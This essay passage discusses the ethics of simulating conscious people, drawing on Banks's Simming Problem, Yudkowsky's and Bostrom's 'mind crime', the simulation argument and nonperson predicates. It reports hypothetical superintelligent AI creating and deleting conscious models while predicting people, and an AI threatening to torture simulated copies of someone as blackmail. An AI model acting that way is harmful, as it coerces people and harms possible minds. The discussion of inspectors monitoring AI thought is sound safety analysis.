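The remaining policy on Banks's list is to create simulated people only if one intends to keep them running indefinitely. This avoids the killing but takes a lot of computing power. If answering one question takes 1,000 runs of a million people each, the simulators have a billion people to look after when they finish. A second question of the same size adds another billion, and after nine questions there are more simulated people than humans on Earth. The number will also grow without further questions if the simulated people can have children.

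Even if a computer could run a person on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, a billion people would need 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A civilisation as rich as the Culture might not mind, but most would eventually have to stop running new simulations to answer their questions. So in practice the policy comes close to avoiding such simulations altogether, except when a question is important enough to justify supporting a new population forever.

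Simulators could save power by slowing the simulation down. Simulating a billion people at a tenth of the speed would take roughly a tenth of the power, and nobody inside would notice. The simulators could also store the simulation's entire state and stop it.

### Pauses and copies

One contributor to *The Simulation Problem (Ethics and computer simulations)*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, says that suspending a saved simulation is nothing like murdering the people in it if it can be restarted. The thread also raises the question of whether this still holds if nobody ever intends to restart it.

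On the deprivation view, if the officer's simulation stops for a century and then continues, she loses nothing from her own life, just as a patient loses nothing important by being unconscious during an operation. If it never continues, she loses everything that deletion would have taken from her, even if the file still exists. Saving a run is still better than deleting it, because it could be resumed. But storing a billion people with no plan to revive them doesn't solve the problem.

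Copies are a harder case. The thousand runs all begin with the same million people, so it may be wrong to count a billion. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent considers the pure case, in which exactly the same life is run many times, simultaneously or one after another. He asks whether this is worth as much as running that many different lives. He calls the view that repetition adds less value than new lives would "replication inferiority", and the view that it adds none "replication futility". He has no fully satisfactory answer and doesn't know of anyone who claims to have one.

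Forecasters have little reason to run exact repeats, because they would learn nothing new from them. They change something each time, so the copies start out identical and then diverge. In one run the officer might marry, and in another she might die in a riot. After twenty years the surviving versions of her would be at least as different from each other as identical twins are, and it would be strange to say that killing one didn't matter because the others were alive.

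Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical ones. Somebody kills one of them ten minutes later. This seems to them less tragic than the death of a being that never split, although they aren't sure what follows. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought personal identity has no stronger basis than psychological continuity, the links of memory and character between earlier and later selves. On that view, a copy whom the forecaster deletes after one day mostly survives in the other copies and loses little more than a day's memories.

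A forecaster could therefore keep runs very short, preserve one and delete the rest, which would leave a million people to support instead of a billion. The same reasoning applies to Banks's "faithful copies" of living people. If a copy is exact and exists for only a day, the original carries on with nearly everything the copy had. Greater fidelity would then make deletion less serious, provided the run was short. But this reasoning depends on a disputed theory of identity. Kent warns that science might one day discover facts that change how we think about identity, as the discovery of DNA changed how we think about fatherhood. The reasoning also doesn't help invented people, who have no original outside the simulation, or copies who spend their one day in agony.

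### Telling them the truth

Banks also mentions a possible duty to tell simulated people what they are. Dainton calls the problem the Deception Objection. Anyone who simulates all of human history deceives billions of people for thousands of simulated years. He thinks future simulators might answer that the deception is wrong but not serious enough to outweigh the gift of existence. This reply has the same weakness as the debt argument, because giving a child life doesn't entitle parents to lie to him throughout it.

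Forecasters do have a better excuse for temporary deception. Gzilt who knew that they were simulated wouldn't react to the news about their holy book as the real Gzilt would, so telling them at the start would ruin the forecast. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers for similar reasons and explain afterwards, although the volunteers have at least agreed to take part in an experiment. Simulators could also tell the simulated Gzilt the truth once they had their forecast.

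NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, quotes Chalmers as saying that discovering that we live in a simulation would be shocking at first, but that he suspects life would go on after a while. He thinks the world around us would still be perfectly real. The discovery would be harder to get over in some simulations than in others. Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* discusses the possibility, which Chalmers raises, that simulators might save money by making only the Earth. Everything beyond the Solar System could then be just patterns of light, which astronomers would have spent their careers mistaking for stars and galaxies.

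The inhabitants of a forecast would also learn that someone had created them to see how they would take bad news, and could still switch them off. They would presumably want to know what was going to happen to them. If the simulators had promised to keep the world running, they could answer honestly without causing much fear. If they planned to delete it, an honest answer would tell everyone that they were about to die, and the deletion would no longer be without warning or, probably, without suffering.

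## Would a superintelligent AI do this, and could it be prevented?

Banks's forecasters know that they are creating people and can at least ask whether they should, but an AI might create people without anyone having decided to. In his December 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI that deals with human beings will look for the model that best predicts what they do and say, including what they say about their own experiences. The most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is also a person.

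Yudkowsky compares this with astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions using systems of circles that looked little like the solar system. Later astronomers modeled each planet's motion from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. If people are like planets in this respect, the best models of them will be the ones that resemble them most. But the decision trees predicted survey answers as well as Park's best prompted agents did, which suggests that resemblance isn't always necessary, though nobody knows how much such shortcuts can predict.

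An AI would also try out many models and throw most of them away. Yudkowsky imagines trillions of hypotheses that are "actually people, who die when they are disproven".

The name "mind crime" came later, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, an AI could commit mind crime without affecting anything outside the system it is confined to. According to EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, Bostrom lists mind crime as one of three ways a superintelligence project could end in existential catastrophe. In one of the others, the AI fulfils its goal in a way its designers never intended, and in the other it turns much of the universe into infrastructure.

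Mind crime doesn't fit this list well. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, one participant objects that mind crime wouldn't stop people from getting on with their lives and could easily happen twice. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Mindcrime*, which Yudkowsky defends in its comments, also says that humanity's future would survive, but adds that the harm could be orders of magnitude greater than all human tragedy so far.

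For years few people discussed the subject, and Arbital remarks that nobody does outside two research institutes, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) then included "mind crime prevention" in a list of aims for governments. The term has since broadened. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) applies it to the abuse or exploitation of any digital mind. That includes people mistreating an AI, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about beings inside one.

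### How it could happen

Arbital describes four routes to mind crime, beginning with models of human beings. Some prediction methods already run many versions of a system at once. A particle filter keeps a large set of guesses, runs each one forward, and replaces those that fit the evidence badly with variations on those that fit well. Suppose an AI negotiating with a diplomat keeps 1,000 models of her and replaces the worst 500 every minute. In an hour it discards 30,000 models. If each was conscious, the AI has killed 30,000 people without the diplomat noticing.

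An AI may need to model people even when its task isn't about them. In Arbital's example, an AI reading the instructions for a toaster oven may have to model the writer's mind to work out what the writer meant.

An AI might also model alien civilisations because it suspected that aliens were nearby, or because it suspected that they were simulating it and it wanted to know what they were like. Under some theories of rational choice, if aliens are running copies of the AI to see what it will do, its decision also determines what the copies do, so it may want to predict the consequences in the aliens' world.

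An AI could also create conscious beings in two ways that don't involve modelling outsiders. The most efficient program for a simple task such as allocating memory might be a self-aware agent. Arbital describes this as less serious if such agents feel neither pleasure nor pain, but they would still die whenever the AI replaced them. An AI that wasn't conscious might also consider upgrading to a conscious design. Testing that design in enough detail could briefly create a conscious being, and the AI might test trillions of designs.

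Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn add that engineers could do the same thing by accident during training, which often creates many half-working agents and makes them compete with one another.

Mind crime can also be deliberate. Grace's notes mention simulating people for blackmail: an AI might threaten to torture copies of somebody unless the original cooperates. They also mention simulating people so that those outside the simulation can no longer be sure whether they are simulated themselves.

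The accidental cases differ most from Banks's, because his civilisations' policies all assume that they can tell when a simulation is alive. An AI that creates people as a by-product of another task, such as reading a toaster manual, never decides whether to create them.

According to Arbital, an AI clever enough to model people in great detail would usually know ways to predict them that take less computation, though a rough model might be a person too. Yudkowsky is also unconvinced that an AI smart enough to simulate people would know not to, because a young AI might create a conscious model of its programmers well before it understood consciousness. Nobody knows whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be conscious.

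Both sources were written about AIs that search explicitly through hypotheses. The language models behind Park's agents don't obviously do that, since one shared network imitated every participant. This is some reassurance about the diplomat, but it isn't evidence about which methods would be efficient for a more capable system.

### Banks's passage reaches LessWrong

Alignment writers had been discussing the idea for four years when *The Hydrogen Sonata* came out. Soon after it was published, a LessWrong commenter posted the whole passage under an essay about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act on that.

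Yudkowsky illustrates the proposal with a man about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. A good model of the man predicts that he will drink it. A helpful AI should instead work out what he would choose if he knew what was in the glass, which means correcting the model's beliefs and running it again. The essay compared this with philosophical theories that equate what is good for you with what a fully informed version of you would recommend. To compare two lives properly, such an adviser might have to live through both.

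Another commenter asked whether there were moral objections to creating a multitude of agents just to evaluate things. Banks's passage raises one, which is that if the models are people, a procedure for finding out what is good for humanity might begin by creating and deleting a great many of them. The essay had mentioned possible responsibilities to simulated agents only in passing. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the model of possible lives should be abstract, to avoid creating people while deciding whether to create them. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this, and compared it to modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

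One reply to the passage was that kindness to simulated people may be the only reasonable moral rule that brings no practical benefit to those who follow it. Treating your neighbours well brings cooperation and prevents feuds, but simulated people can't help you or take revenge, unless you also have to let them join your society. Somebody else suggested that cruelty to simulated people might make us treat each other worse, and that researchers could look for this effect by comparing players who torment characters in computer games with players who don't.

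The reply about cooperation doesn't show that the rule is wrong, since we owe decency even to those who can't repay it. But it does explain why the rule would be hard to sustain. Self-interest gives some support to most moral rules, but it wouldn't support this one.

Another commenter thought that anyone who finds they have become a vengeful god should obviously create an afterlife, and was surprised that nobody in a Banks novel had thought of it. Nexon notes that Banks had written about something similar in *Look to Windward*, where the members of one species who have Sublimed find no heaven waiting for them, so they build one for their dead. Simulators who did this would avoid the killing, and could make the afterlife as pleasant as they liked because it wouldn't have to predict anything. But it would need power indefinitely, and it wouldn't undo what people had suffered during the forecast.

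### Are cleverer beings kinder?

Banks's Argument of Increasing Decency is more hopeful. As Nexon quotes it, the argument links cruelty to stupidity, and intelligence to imagination, empathy and good behaviour. By this argument, anyone clever enough to build a simulation that could fool a Mind "pretty much had to be decent".

The novel immediately casts doubt on this. In its characters' experience, cleverer beings have gradually taken over from less clever ones while respecting their rights, and violence has declined. But if their universe is a simulation, the simulators could have arranged that history, which would make it useless as evidence of the simulators' own character.

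Banks (2012) nevertheless wrote that he personally "cleave[d] to" the argument, in a reply to Nexon and other contributors in *The Hydrogen Sonata Forum* on 23 December 2012. He added a rule from his novel *Transition*: we may at least tentatively discount any philosophical explanation that makes no more sense than solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. The rule is a reason not to worry about being in a deceptive simulation, but it gives no reason to think that clever beings are kind.

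In Banks's interlude on the Simming Problem, some civilisations delete simulated galaxies for fun, which is a counterexample to the idea that greater intelligence brings decency. Banks could answer that these civilisations are a tiny minority and perhaps not clever enough to fool a Mind, but they are still far cleverer than we are.

Most alignment writers accept the opposing view, known as the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A chess program doesn't start caring about its opponent's feelings as it improves. Even some people who doubt that AI is especially dangerous accept part of this. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the case for danger he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Grace's notes, also holds that being smart is different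 from wanting something, but he argues from this that a superintelligence needn't want to conquer anybody.

The thesis implies that intelligence alone is no reason to expect superintelligent simulators to be kind, though it doesn't predict cruelty. Kindness wouldn't be enough to prevent accidental mind crime, because an AI that cared deeply about simulated people would still have to recognise which of its own computations were people.

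### One civilisation is enough

Whether simulators are generally decent also affects the odds that we are simulated. Bostrom argues in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001) that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they have enormous computing power, almost none of the survivors run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation.

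The argument comes down to counting. Let *p* be the share of civilisations that survive long enough, *f* the share of those that run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If all the populations are about the same size, the fraction of people who are simulated is

*pfN* / (*pfN* + 1).

Suppose 1,000 civilisations all survive, and 999 of them refuse on ethical grounds to simulate anybody, but the last runs 10,000 populations. Then *p* is 1, *f* is 0.001 and *N* is 10,000, so *pfN* is 10. The simulated fraction of all the people who ever live is therefore 10/11, or about 91%, even though 99.9% of civilisations ran no simulations.

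An ethical ban can keep simulated people rare only if practically every civilisation adopts it and can enforce it on its own members. Enforcement would be difficult because simulations could run so quickly. By Bostrom's rough estimate, a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second, so 10,000 such histories would take under a thousandth of a second. Bostrom also doubts that civilisations would all agree on a ban, because we tend to regard the existence of the human race as a good thing.

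But the ban isn't pointless if one civilisation ignores it. If all 1,000 had run as many simulations as that one, they would have simulated ten million populations instead of 10,000. Abstaining hardly changes the odds that any given person is simulated, but it prevents nearly all of whatever harm the simulations would have done.

Bostrom's argument also suggests a selfish reason to treat simulated people kindly. Simulators may be simulated themselves, and whoever is running them might treat them according to how they treat their own creations. This reason is weak, though, because nobody knows what behavior those beings would reward.

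Rivalry gives simulators more immediate reasons to mistreat the people they simulate. One contributor to LessWrong imagines a Pentagon analyst in the year 2180 who tests a military campaign by copying a simulated world. The analyst runs the simulation until 2190 to catch delayed effects, then stops it to save money. Campaigners object, but a country that gave up the most accurate simulations would hand its rivals an advantage, and a hedge fund that did so would lose to its competitors. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn similarly argue that legal protections for digital workers might erode as business moved to countries without such protections.

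This argument assumes that simulations containing real people would predict better than any alternative, which, as Banks says, is only sometimes true. Where it is true, the history of biological weapons is a discouraging precedent for a ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a huge programme, and a simulation would be much easier to hide than a weapons factory. The same contributor hopes that companies might at least pay for an afterlife, because it would be good publicity. That seems more realistic than a ban, since an afterlife would begin after the forecast was finished and so wouldn't make it less accurate.

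### Testing for persons

Yudkowsky's remedy for the accidental cases is a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a program before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. The AI would run only the programs that passed, and could still reason about the others without running them.

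Such a test is easier to devise than a full explanation of consciousness, because it only has to identify some things that aren't people and can answer "don't know" about the rest. A test that always answered "don't know" would never make a mistake, but it would be useless. A slightly better one might identify any single equation as not a person, including the council's formula for the swimming-pool vote. But the AI needs a test that can clear programs complex enough to predict human beings well, and in 2008 Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test that did anything useful. An older version of LessWrong's mind crime article describes him as pessimistic about finding one in time.

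Arbital gives several reasons for pessimism. One is that the test can't simply approve whole categories of program. Even a simulation of gravity could contain a person, because a large enough system of moving bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs one. Another is that an AI searching for accurate predictions would tend to select programs that the test wrongly passes. Suppose the test catches 99% of the programs that are people. If people are the best predictors of people, the best model that passes is unusually likely to come from the remaining 1%. One commenter adds that the test must also not create anyone, which rules out running the program and asking it how it feels.

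Choosing a test means betting on a theory of consciousness, and Seth and the functionalists disagree about which theory is right. If consciousness requires life, a correct test would approve every program on an ordinary digital computer, but the same test would approve the killing of trillions if functionalism is true. Assuming functionalism is more cautious, but it would forbid many useful programs.

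In 2008, a reader suggested to Yudkowsky that we build the AI first and let it work out what counts as a person. He replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Arbital calls this a problem of development order. Asking an AI to predict what we would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought seems especially likely to make it simulate people thinking for that long.

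The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes this in the comments on the Arbital article. He doubts that the first AI able to reasonably predict Yudkowsky's answers to questions of the form "Might this be mind crime?" would do serious harm. With even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views, it would predict that he would object to a literal simulation of himself thinking for a thousand years, and it could avoid borderline cases or ask about them. Christiano adds that an AI able to overpower humanity but unable to reason like this would be catastrophic for other reasons. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could have plenty of his writing on the subject and still be confused about how to apply it to actual programs.

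Christiano has the stronger argument for crude cases. Today's chatbots, which scientists broadly agree aren't conscious, can already discuss whether a computation described in plain English might be mind crime, so some useful advice is available without simulating anybody. Yudkowsky's reply still applies to harder cases, where the AI has only millions of lines of code or numbers and no plain-English description.

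### Rules and inspectors

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that regulations may have to restrict what an AI does in private thought, because it could create and abuse conscious beings within its own mind. Society would also need to monitor privately owned computers, through something like child protection services. To preserve privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that examines everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and forgets the rest. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

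They also consider acting. A contented digital actor may play a character in agony, as a human actor may. But if the AI's version of method acting creates an inner model of the character that really suffers, the performance is wrong even if the actor feels fine.

Bostrom and Shulman propose these ideas very tentatively. The rules would help most against deliberate abuse, where an inspector might find plans, records or a simulated prison. In accidental cases, the inspector could see every computation and still not know which ones were people, which is also the difficulty in designing a nonperson predicate. Encryption might also hide some computations from the inspector.

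One precaution doesn't depend on solving that problem. Arbital suggests that an AI investigating consciousness could store every possible person it computes instead of discarding them, and Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose preserving early AIs so that a later society can compensate them. Storage could allow us to revive someone we had failed to recognise as a person, but the AI negotiating with the diplomat would have to store another 30,000 files every hour.
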